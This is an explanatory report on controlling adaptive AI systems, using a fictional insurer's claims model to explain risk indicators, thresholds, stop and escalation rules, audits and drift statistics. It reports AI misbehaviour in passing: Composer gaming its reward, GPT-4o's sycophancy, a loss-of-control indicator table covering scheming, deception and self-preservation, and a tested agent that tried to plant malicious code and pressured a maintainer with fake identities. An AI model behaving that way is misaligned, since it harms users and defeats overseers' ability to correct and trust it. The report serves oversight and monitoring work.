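# Controlling adaptive AI in organisations: monitoring, risk indicators, stop and escalation criteria, audits and legal evidence

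## Adaptive AI and the parts of a system for controlling it

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour changes after an organisation deploys it. It may keep learning from the cases it handles, its supplier may update it, or the documents and tools it works with may change. Fraud detection, automated trading, customer-service assistants and coding agents can all be adaptive. The managers responsible for these systems often cannot explain why a system produced a particular result. They use controls that banks and other firms already apply to operational risk (the risk of loss from failing processes, people or systems). These controls are indicators with limits, alarms, written rules for stopping, escalation to senior staff, records and audits.

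A fictional insurer shows how these parts fit together. Its model ("the claims model") reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. Each week it recommends refusing 500 of 5,000 claims, and a human handler confirms or overrules each of these refusals before the insurer sends a letter. The insurer loses money when it wrongly pays a claim, and wrongly refusing one harms a customer, who may never appeal.

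### Three ways a system changes after launch

Some models keep learning from live data. The claims model would be one of them if the insurer retrained it every night on the handlers' latest decisions. Cursor, which sells a code editor, uses reinforcement learning to update its coding model, Composer. It turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model to earn more of them. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the full cycle takes about five hours, including tests before each release.

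The tests did not prevent Composer from learning unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so broken calls were never penalised and Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised bad code but not a failure to write code. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed the shift in their monitoring and changed the reward. Both accounts come from Cursor and concern faults that it caught, so they do not indicate how many it missed.

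Other models stay fixed until the supplier changes them. If the claims model runs on a language model that the insurer rents, its behaviour can shift even if the insurer has changed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to the company's coding product in March and April 2026. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it released a change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. These changes did not alter the underlying model or affect customers who called it directly through Anthropic's programming interface. A customer who tracked only the model's version number would have missed the first two changes.

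Anthropic's own staff also had trouble detecting the bug, which passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Users' complaints were at first hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback. Outsiders with good logs could still measure changes in the product's behaviour. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the product had become more likely to start editing without first researching the problem. Anthropic's account describes largely the same symptoms but does not confirm every claim in that analysis.

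Agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can change even when the model inside them does not. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists four things that a self-improving agent can alter: the model's parameters, its memory of past cases, its tools, and the order in which it does its work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how memory alone can cause trouble. The agent stores episodes that earned good feedback, retrieves them for similar tasks, and so turns what worked under one set of conditions into a general rule. The claims model, for example, might store a refusal as a success because the customer did not appeal. It would then have a precedent for refusing the next customer with a similar claim, whether or not the first refusal was right.

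An adaptive agent can become less safe even if nobody gives it harmful material. In the experiments in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models that trained on their own output became less safe even when that output contained nothing explicitly unsafe. A workflow change as innocuous as combining several answers into one could also raise the rate of unsafe behaviour. These laboratory results show that the decline can happen, but not how often it happens in companies.

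European law uses a narrower concept of adaptiveness. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the term in the EU's AI Act as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use. A supplier's update would not count as adaptiveness on that reading. The Commission adds that a system need not be adaptive to fall under the Act, so an insurer cannot avoid the Act by switching off a system's learning.

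### Why a test before launch is not enough

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, give two reasons why testing before deployment is not enough for AI systems in general. Developers test mostly under controlled conditions, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and many AI systems give different outputs for the same input. An adaptive system may also have changed since it was tested, so the test result may no longer apply. Cursor, for example, can test a version in the morning and replace it by the afternoon. A supplier can also replace the version its customers use without telling them. An agent may keep the same version number for a year and still behave differently once its memory has filled up.

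Conditions outside the system also change. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between them. The claims model's inputs drift when it receives far more reports of water damage after a storm. Its outputs drift when the share of claims it recommends refusing rises from 10 to 12 per cent. The relation between claims and correct answers drifts when the insurer rewrites its policy terms, so that a claim it would rightly have refused last year now deserves payment.

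Managers can sometimes follow all this by looking inside the model. In *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026) describe a bank that chose a simple statistical model for raising credit limits so that staff could interpret its decisions. They consider the traditional methods of tracing and explaining a decision less effective for complex neural networks, and recommend judging the outcomes against ethical, regulatory and professional standards instead.

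That leaves a manager with two ways to control the model. The first is to measure what goes in, what comes out and what happens to the people affected. The second is to limit what the model is allowed to do. For example, the insurer can let it recommend refusals but not send letters, cap the size of the claims it handles, or restrict which files it can open. Neither method requires anyone to know why the model refused a particular claim, but someone must decide beforehand which results are unacceptable.

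### What to measure: KPI, KRI and KCI

The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), a guide from a professional body for risk managers, distinguishes three uses of a measurement. A key performance indicator (KPI) measures how well a system does its job. The insurer's KPI for the claims model is the average number of days from claim to decision.

A key risk indicator (KRI) gives early warning that harm is becoming more likely. Each week an experienced handler re-examines 100 randomly chosen recommendations to refuse, without knowing what the first handler decided, and counts the wrong ones. This count is a KRI because it can rise weeks before appeals and complaints do.

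A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard is working. Here the safeguard is the handler who confirms each refusal, and the danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. So the insurer adds 20 invented claims with wrong recommendations to the handlers' queue each week and counts how many of the wrong recommendations they catch.

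Now suppose the supplier updates the language model. When a claim was missing paperwork, the old version requested it from the customer, but the new version recommends refusing the claim. Recommendations to refuse rise from 500 to 600 a week.

| Indicator | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| KPI: average days from claim to decision | 6 | 4 |
| KRI: wrong recommendations in a sample of 100 refusals | 3 | 6 |
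| KCI: planted errors that handlers catch, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |

The KPI has improved, so a manager who watches only that figure would miss the growing harm. Before the update, the model made about 15 wrong recommendations to refuse each week (3 per cent of 500). Handlers missed one in ten, so about 1.5 got past them. After the update, the model makes 36 a week (6 per cent of 600) and handlers miss three in ten, so about 11 get past. The harm has grown sevenfold, while the KRI has only doubled. This calculation assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, which the insurer would have to check.

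OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the tests before launch generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company relied on the favourable results and launched the update. It had many performance indicators but no launch test for this behaviour, known as sycophancy, and no risk indicator for the harm that occurred.

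Whether a number measures performance, a control or risk depends on who uses it. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of the number of trades that a bank has not yet confirmed with the other party. This number measures performance for the dealers, a control for the team that confirms trades, and risk for the team that must settle them.

A KRI and a KCI work best as a pair. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), written for developers of the most advanced models, proposes rules of the form "if the risk indicator reaches this value, the control indicator must reach that one", and development pauses until it does. The insurer could adopt a similar rule that if more than 5 of the 100 sampled recommendations are wrong, handlers must be catching at least 18 of the 20 planted errors, or the model stops recommending refusals. The 5 and the 18 are thresholds, indicator values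 that determine when a set response must follow. The insurer should derive them from its risk tolerance, the most harm it has decided to accept, such as five wrong refusals a week getting past the handlers.

### Once around the control loop

On Friday the sample contains six wrong recommendations, which is over the limit of five, so the head of claims receives an alert. It could be a false alarm, meaning an alert raised when nothing relevant has changed. If the true error rate were still 3 per cent, a sample of 100 would contain six or more errors about one week in twelve. If the change is real, the detection delay is the time since the supplier's update, and customers have been receiving bad letters throughout that period.

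If the head of claims cannot explain the count by noon on Monday, the matter goes to the chief risk officer. This is escalation, which means passing a problem to someone with more authority within a set time. Many organisations seem to be weak at this. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on complained that it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. At a global bank that Lanzolla and colleagues studied, executives blamed the failings of an AI fraud detector mainly on how its alerts were handled. Some alerts went to the wrong team, and others stayed open because no group was responsible for the next step. The bank mapped the path of an alert and assigned responsibility for each decision. This account is based on interviews, without published before-and-after figures, but it fits what the workshop participants described.

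The handlers caught only 14 planted errors, so the insurer's rule now applies. This rule is a stop criterion, a condition written down in advance under which the insurer must restrict or halt the system. The model stops recommending refusals, and handlers decide without a recommendation. They are the fallback, though an earlier version of the model could also serve as one. A halted system is in a safe state only when it does no further harm, including through instructions it has already sent, so someone must also hold back the refusal letters waiting in the mailing system.

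OpenAI's response to the flattering update followed much the same order. The company finished the release on a Friday and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Meanwhile the insurer records the model version, the claim, the recommendation, the handler's decision, the alarm, and who did what about it and when. An outsider should later be able to use this audit trail to reconstruct both the decision on a claim and the supervision of the model. In an audit, someone who does not run the system then examines it against stated criteria to test whether the loop worked as the insurer had documented it.

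Before restarting the system, the insurer needs to find the cause of the fault, correct it, and run a new test that includes the kind of claim that exposed it. It would be wise to have the system process only a fraction of the claims at first. After its three faulty changes, Anthropic similarly promised broader tests, waiting periods and gradual release for any change that might make the model's work worse.

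### Control, oversight and who does what

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that laws and standards use "control" and "oversight" almost interchangeably. They use "control" for operational measures applied before or while a system runs to prevent failures, and "oversight" for review after the event and the policy and governance that hold people to account. The cap on claim size is a control, while the quarterly study of wrong refusals is oversight and can prevent failures only if someone then uses a control.

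Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot, and all oversight depends on being able to detect failures. Manheim and Homewood are therefore wary of the "human in the loop". For example, a claims handler who has 40 seconds per claim and a target for agreeing with the model merely signs off its decisions. The step becomes a real control if the handler has time, the full file and the authority to overrule the model. An organisation chart would not show this difference, which is a good reason to have a key control indicator (KCI).

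Large firms divide this work in a fairly standard way. The team that runs the claims model watches the detailed indicators and responds to the first alarms. Senior managers own the risk and decide whether to continue. A separate risk function, under a chief risk officer, runs the process and challenges those decisions. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that this officer should not also own the risks, because deadlines would then influence the officer's advice. Internal audit checks the whole system and reports to the board's audit committee, using outside specialists where it lacks technical knowledge. The board sees a small number of indicators and compares them with the risk tolerance.

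### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether such controls work is uneven. Thresholds and false-alarm rates can be derived from theory, provided its assumptions hold for the system in question. Engineering analysis can show that a stop button fails to halt a letter already queued for sending, but not whether anyone will press the button. Experiments measure how well people supervise machines, though often in artificial tasks. Field studies cover real systems but can seldom establish what would have happened without the monitoring. Companies' reports on their own failures are detailed, but include only the failures they noticed and chose to publish. Auditors can test practice against records if they get access to both. Regulations set out what authorities demand, which may not be what works. Court records preserve the evidence that judges ordered or relied on, but only for the small share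 of disputes that reached court.

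## Theory: setting risk indicators and their limits

The insurer's stop rule depends on two numbers, 5 wrong refusals in a sample of 100 and 18 planted errors caught out of 20. Both need a justification, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a paper mainly from the organisation SaferAI, offers a way to derive them. Any organisation that can count its errors can follow the paper's four steps: state a risk tolerance, model how harm comes about, turn that model into pairs of KRI and KCI thresholds, and attach a response to each pair.

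### From a risk tolerance to a pair of thresholds

The framework's preferred tolerance combines probability and severity over a period, such as a limit on the chance of a given sum of damage in a year. If severity cannot be quantified, the framework allows a described scenario with a probability attached. Its example is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

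Wrongful refusals are common enough to count, so the insurer can set the limit as a number. Suppose it wants to extend the claims model to all its branches, which would raise the number of claims from about 260,000 a year to 500,000. The board decides that at most 1,000 wrongful refusals a year may reach customers. This limit treats a refused claim for a phone the same as one for a house fire, so the board might add a second limit in money.

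The next step is to trace how a wrongful refusal happens: the model recommends refusing a valid claim, and the handler misses the error. Let N be the number of claims a year, p the share of all claims that the model wrongly recommends refusing, and c the share of those errors that handlers catch. Then:

wrongful refusals per year = N × p × (1 − c)

If handlers catch 90 per cent of the errors, p can be at most 2 per cent, because 500,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1,000. If they catch 80 per cent, they miss twice as many, which doubles the harm at the same error rate, so p can be at most 1 per cent. An organisation therefore needs to state what share of errors the handlers catch before it can set a meaningful limit on the model's error rate.

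The insurer's weekly sample covers only recommendations to refuse, so it does not measure p directly. If the model recommends refusing a tenth of all claims, a p of 2 per cent corresponds to 20 wrong recommendations in a sample of 100.

| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | c | Highest acceptable p | Same limit in a sample of 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.95 | 4% | 40 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 2% | 20 |
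| 16 | 0.80 | 1% | 10 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.5% | 5 |

These figures show two gaps in the insurer's rule. It sets no minimum for the handlers while the sample contains five errors or fewer, yet at five errors the insurer would exceed its tolerance if they caught only 11 of the 20 planted errors. It also lets the model run with 30 errors in 100 as long as handlers catch 18 planted errors, and then 1,500 wrongful refusals a year would get through. A better rule would always require handlers to catch at least 12 planted errors, raise that minimum to 18 once the sample shows more than 5 errors, and halt the model if the sample shows more than 20. The last column also depends on how often the model refuses claims. If its refusal rate rises from 10 to 12 per cent of claims, a p of 2 per cent appears as about 17 errors in the sample, and a limit of 20 is too loose.

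The last step is the response, which for a developer is to pause until it meets the KCI threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published policies, likewise checks for a control threshold to match every risk threshold. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. Developers of advanced models have few safeguards against the worst risks, so their main choice is how capable a model to build. The insurer has more options, because it can correct the model, give handlers more time, or send the model fewer claims. With p at 2 per cent and c at 0.8, halving the model's load to 250,000 claims would keep the insurer within its tolerance.

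The framework also divides the tolerance among sources of harm. If the insurer runs a separate fraud filter and the board allows it 300 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals, the claims model has 700 left. With c at 0.9, its p can then be at most 1.4 per cent.

These calculations need accurate inputs. The value of c must describe the errors the model really makes, and p and c can worsen together, since an update can make mistakes both more frequent and more plausible, and so harder to catch. In an adaptive system, a yearly average can hide the damage. Suppose p is 1 per cent and c is 0.9, so that about 10 wrongful refusals a week reach customers, or 500 a year, which is half the insurer's allowance. If an update then raises p to 3 per cent and lowers c to 0.7, about 87 a week reach customers, and the spare half of the allowance lasts six and a half weeks. The insurer has to notice the change and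 undo it within that time, so its risk tolerance also limits how long detection can take.

### Other sources for a limit

Many organisations would base their limits on their own past performance. If handlers working alone used to wrongly refuse 1,500 claims a year, the insurer could accept any model that wrongly refuses no more than that. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this principle and reports that AI developers use many different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models.

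The choice of baseline matters a great deal for a system that changes often. If the insurer compares each monthly update with the version before it and tolerates up to 5 per cent more errors, twelve updates could raise the error rate by 80 per cent even though each one passes the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls a similar build-up across the models of different companies "risk creep". The Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reported in June 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, while Meta asked whether a model enabled "net new" outcomes. The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. This objection hardly applies to an insurer checking its own updates, and the insurer should keep comparing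 them with one fixed version.

In some industries the regulator sets the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Under British nuclear rules, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Some limits are stricter where people are vulnerable, as for American oil and gas facilities near schools and hospitals. The insurer could similarly set a stricter limit for customers who live on disability payments. A company that chooses its own limit decides how much harm other people must bear, which is a good reason to prefer a regulator's limit where one exists. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators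 the most legitimate bodies to set such limits.

Scenario tests help with conditions past data do not cover. The insurer might suppose a storm triples the weekly load and hurried handlers catch only 60 per cent of errors. Even with p unchanged at 1 per cent, about 115 wrongful refusals would go out that week instead of 10. The insurer would need to tighten a limit that looked safe in an ordinary week, or have extra handlers on call.

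Experts can estimate what nobody has yet measured. The SaferAI framework suggests a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. They might decide which hacking task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Tests built from such tasks are tied to a stated real-world risk, unlike ordinary benchmarks. The insurer could ask experienced handlers to estimate c before launch, then replace their estimates with measurements.

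The limit needs a safety margin, whatever its source. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that allows for changes in the system, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that fail. If the insurer halts the model at 10 errors in 100 instead of 20, it stays within its tolerance even if handlers catch only 80 per cent of errors rather than the assumed 90.

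### Capability thresholds and actual harm

Developers of advanced models mostly base their limits on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. In an invented example from the SaferAI paper, a developer whose model solves 60 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. Developers often use two thresholds in sequence. The Frontier Model Forum describes a first threshold for the dangerous ability and a second for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model anyway.

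This approach is indirect because nobody can wait for biological attacks to happen before assessing the risk. Koessler and colleagues regard capability as a better stand-in for risk than the amount of computing used in training, and as easier to measure than risk itself. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds while risk estimates remain poor.

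Capability is still a rough guide to harm. Two insurers could rent the same language model, one to draft recommendations and the other to send letters without review. The model would score the same in both firms, but the second firm's customers would be in much greater danger. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the setting. They also consider these thresholds poorly suited to harms like violations of fundamental rights, which a performance test may not reveal.

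Measures of actual harm, such as successful appeals, have the opposite weakness of arriving late. For frequent, moderate harms like wrongful refusals, it makes sense to base the halt on the errors found in the weekly sample and to use capability only to trigger a new assessment. For example, if an update lets the claims model write to customers, the insurer should redo its risk model before turning that ability on.

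Both kinds of threshold must be clear enough to apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends defining thresholds so that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. The insurer therefore needs to define a wrong refusal precisely enough that two experienced handlers reach the same verdict on the same file. If they disagree about four files in 100, a limit of five in 100 has little meaning.

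### Seven warning indicators for loss of control

For some harms, there is no count of past cases and no agreed test. One is loss of control, in which an AI system departs from its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), proposes seven indicators for it. The report borrows a method from military intelligence that separates indicators, meaning behaviour to watch for, from indications, meaning evidence that the behaviour is happening. The last column below adapts the seven indicators to the claims model, assuming it works as an agent with its own tools.

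| Indicator | Behaviour | Possible sign at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply | Stated reasons for a refusal do not match the files the agent opened |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Doubtful refusals go mostly to the handler who overrules least |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Answers about the same claim differ between tests and live use |
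| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Errors vanish from the log, or old behaviour returns after a correction |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, money or help beyond set limits | Unusual permission requests or network connections |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal, which shows only in new situations | Good test results, but poor decisions on a new type of policy |
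| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour during use | Unlogged changes, or a slow decline in accuracy |

Some of these indicators are easier for a company to quantify than others. The insurer can set the limit for unauthorised access at zero, so that one unapproved connection suspends the agent. Drift shows up in the weekly sample. Scheming is much harder to measure, because a mismatch between the agent's reasons and its actions may also come from an ordinary error.

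Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any of the behaviour, to 5, where control has broken down. A later case shows that assigning these levels takes considerable judgement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) placed several incidents at Level 2. In one of them, an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The analysis found three indicators in this case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The February scheme lists three or more indicators in a single case under Level 4, but it also lists isolated incidents in real use under Level 2 and has no rule for which condition prevails when both apply. A company that wants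 a warning level to trigger a halt would have to set that rule in advance.

### Guesses, targets and unknown risks

Critics can fairly object that the probability of a rare harm is a guess. For example, the claims model might refuse every flood claim in a region one night. Three years without such an accident would prove little, because an accident with a one-in-five chance each year has about a 50% chance of not happening in three years. According to the SaferAI framework, current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that its control thresholds keep risk below the tolerance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on the state of the art.

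One way to estimate the risk of a rare event is to break it into steps that experts can judge separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from an estimate of the risk without AI. Experts then use a model's test results to estimate how the model would change each step. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied this method to nine scenarios with nine experts. It also used language models as estimators, and one expert checked their figures for implausible values. The method is more systematic than a single guess, but it still depends on a few people's opinions.

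Ranges are still useful. If the insurer knows only that p lies between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent and c between 0.8 and 0.95, it can expect between 125 and 1,500 wrongful refusals a year. The midpoints of p and c give 625, which is acceptable, but 1,500 is not. The board must therefore decide whether its limit applies to the best estimate or to the upper end of the range. It cannot avoid this choice by declining to estimate. The SaferAI paper argues that a developer without a stated tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but in a form outsiders cannot read. If the estimate is written down, even a rough one, outsiders can challenge it.

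Indicators can also mislead once people work towards them. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being informative when it becomes a target. Suppose the invented claims in the handlers' queue all have similar policy numbers. Handlers who notice will catch 19 of the 20 planted errors while still missing three in ten real ones. With p at 1 per cent, the insurer would calculate 250 wrongful refusals a year when the true number was 1,500. Managers face the same temptation, and Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

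An adaptive system can distort an indicator even when every employee is honest. If the insurer retrains the claims model every night on the handlers' decisions, the share of overruled recommendations can fall because the model is right more often or because it learns to refuse the sort of claim where a tired handler confirms the refusal. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to agree with users because agreement earned high satisfaction scores in training. OpenAI's flattering update similarly pleased users in its trial.

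The remedy is to keep the measurement separate from whatever is being improved. The results of the weekly re-examination should not be used to train the model or set anyone's bonus. Someone outside the claims department should write the planted cases and keep changing them. The insurer can also telephone a random group of refused customers each month. If their accounts get worse while the official indicators improve, it should suspect the indicators. Indicators can still become unreliable despite these measures, so the insurer will have to replace some of them over time.

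The hardest risks to cover are those that nobody has thought of. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can specify most failures in advance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended settings. Lists of known risks help, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that they can look more complete than they are, and that databases of past incidents over-represent events that attracted attention. If the claims model began asking customers for so many documents that some gave up, it would not have refused them, so N × p × (1 − c) would not count them and both of the insurer's indicators would stay green.

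The SaferAI framework addresses unforeseen risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for problems without a fixed list of risks. When they find a serious new risk, the developer revises its risk model and thresholds. Adaptive systems need this process repeated after substantial changes. The insurer should also track a few broad outcomes that can reveal a problem even when its cause is unknown, such as the share of claims that end in payment and the share that customers abandon. A daily cap on refusal letters would limit the damage from any fault that works through those letters, including unforeseen faults. The cap would not help customers who gave up because of the paperwork, and only the count of abandoned claims would reveal those cases.

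## Theory: telling a real change from noise

The insurer's limits apply to the model's true error rate, but the insurer sees only samples, and the number of errors in a sample varies by chance. A sensitive alarm often goes off when nothing has changed, while a less sensitive one leaves customers exposed for longer after a harmful change. The insurer can calculate both effects before it chooses an alarm.

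### False alarms against delay

Suppose the insurer rechecks 400 randomly chosen decisions of every kind each week to measure p directly. Normally the model wrongly recommends refusing 1 per cent of claims, so an average sample contains four errors. The limit is 2 per cent, the highest p that fits the board's risk tolerance when handlers catch 90 per cent of errors. The alarm goes off when a weekly sample contains 10 or more errors.

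If errors occur independently, their number follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly x errors in n decisions is C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x), where p is the error rate and C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x decisions out of n. Summing this for all x from 10 upwards gives the chance of an alarm in a given week. When p is 1 per cent, that chance is 0.8 per cent, or about one false alarm every 128 weeks. When p is 2 per cent, it is only 28 per cent. Detecting the change then takes an average of 1 / 0.28, or about three and a half weeks, and 7 per cent of such changes would go unnoticed for more than eight weeks.

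| Rechecks a week | Alarm at | Weeks with a false alarm | Chance of catching a rise to 2% in a given week | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 errors | 5% | 55% | 1.8 weeks |
| 400 | 10 errors | 0.8% | 28% | 3.5 weeks |
| 400 | 12 errors | 0.08% | 11% | 9.1 weeks |
| 1,600 | 27 errors | 0.7% | 84% | 1.2 weeks |

With 400 rechecks a week, the insurer can move the alarm threshold to detect a change sooner or to get fewer false alarms, but not both. With 1,600, it can cut the detection delay by two thirds without more false alarms. However, if each recheck takes 15 minutes, the weekly work grows from 100 hours to 400, or from two and a half full-time staff to ten.

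Staff can do fewer rechecks by drawing the large sample only when the small one looks suspicious. If the 400 decisions contain eight or more errors, staff recheck another 1,600 from the same week and raise the alarm only if those 1,600 contain at least 27 errors. If the error rate rises to 2 per cent, this plan has a 46 per cent chance of catching the rise each week, so detection takes 2.2 weeks on average. It gives one false alarm in about 2,800 weeks and, while the error rate is normal, adds an average of only 80 rechecks a week.

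### Fifty indicators at once

Most organisations watch more than one indicator. If the insurer has 50 independent indicators, each with a false alarm in 0.78 per cent of weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is 1 − (1 − 0.0078)^50, or 32 per cent. At that rate, staff may start to ignore alarms. Over a year, even a single indicator has a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

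Repeated checks also increase the risk of a false alarm within a single text. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies detectors that check each token (a word or part of a word) to find where a language model's output starts to contain made-up content. Such a detector can raise a false alarm at any token, so in a text of about 120 tokens, the false-alarm rate per token has to be about 0.01 per cent to keep false alarms to 1 per cent of texts.

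The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate α by the number of indicators K. Šidák's correction, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K), is slightly less strict but assumes independent indicators. If the insurer accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of weeks, each of the 50 indicators may give one in about 0.1 per cent of weeks under either formula. The alarm threshold for the error count must then rise from 10 errors to 12. This lowers the weekly chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 2 per cent from 28 to 11 per cent, and the mean delay grows from three and a half weeks to nine.

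Holm's version of the correction loosens the limit after each indicator that passes the strictest test, so it misses slightly fewer changes. The insurer would gain more by letting fewer indicators raise alarms. If only five can do so and staff use the other 45 to look for causes afterwards, about 4 per cent of weeks bring a false alarm, and each of the five keeps its 28 per cent chance of catching the change.

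### Drift in inputs and outputs

Finding errors takes experienced staff, whereas the insurer can count the claims that come in and the recommendations that go out automatically. Banks do this for credit models with the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into groups and compare each group's present share, P_j, with its share when they built the model, q_j:

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

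Suppose motor claims fall from 50 to 40 per cent of the total after a storm, water damage rises from 20 to 35, theft falls from 20 to 15, and other claims stay at 10. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.022 + 0.084 + 0.014 + 0 = 0.12. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule of thumb in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one.

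The rule is poor at detecting changes in the model's recommendations. If the share of refusals rises from 10 to 12 per cent, the PSI is only 0.004, although the model recommends refusing 100 more of the 5,000 claims each week. Refusals would have to reach about 21 per cent before the PSI passed 0.1.

A limit should therefore depend on sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues set one by simulation: draw many samples of the same size from the original distribution, calculate the PSI of each, and take the value that only 5 per cent exceed. For 5,000 claims and two outcomes, this value is about 0.0008, so a PSI of 0.004 is very unlikely to be due to chance. In very large samples, however, even trivial changes can be statistically significant. In one of their examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50 to 50.5 per cent. This change is significant under a standard test but too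 small to matter. The insurer therefore needs one limit for whether a change is real and another for whether it is large enough to act on.

Small samples can make the PSI useless. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five drift detectors for 30 simulated days on income data that did not drift. With the common PSI limit of 0.2, the alarm went off on all 30 days with 50 records per day, on 29 days with 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. Chance explains this result, because with ten groups, random variation alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the number of records, which is 0.18 for 50 records.

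The experiment also shows that a detector needs more than a low false-alarm rate. One detector, maximum mean discrepancy, hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, also raised few false alarms but detected the strongest drift on up to 90 per cent of days. The detailed counts are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, so the experiment does not support Singh's claim that the correction reduced false alarms.

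A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ P_j × log2(P_j / q_j), in bits. The PSI is the sum of this divergence in both directions, with natural logarithms. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose using the divergence to monitor AI agents. One alarm covers the outcomes of an agent's last 300 transactions, and another covers its last 200 tool calls. They set each threshold by simulating 5,000 samples and apply a Bonferroni correction for the two alarms. They have not yet tested the system on real data.

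Whether the alarm detects a small change depends on how many decisions the window contains. A rise in refusals from 10 to 12 per cent gives a divergence of 0.003 bits. With 300 decisions, the simulated threshold would be about 0.02 bits, so the alarm would not go off. It would go off with a week's 5,000 decisions, because the threshold would then be about 0.001 bits.

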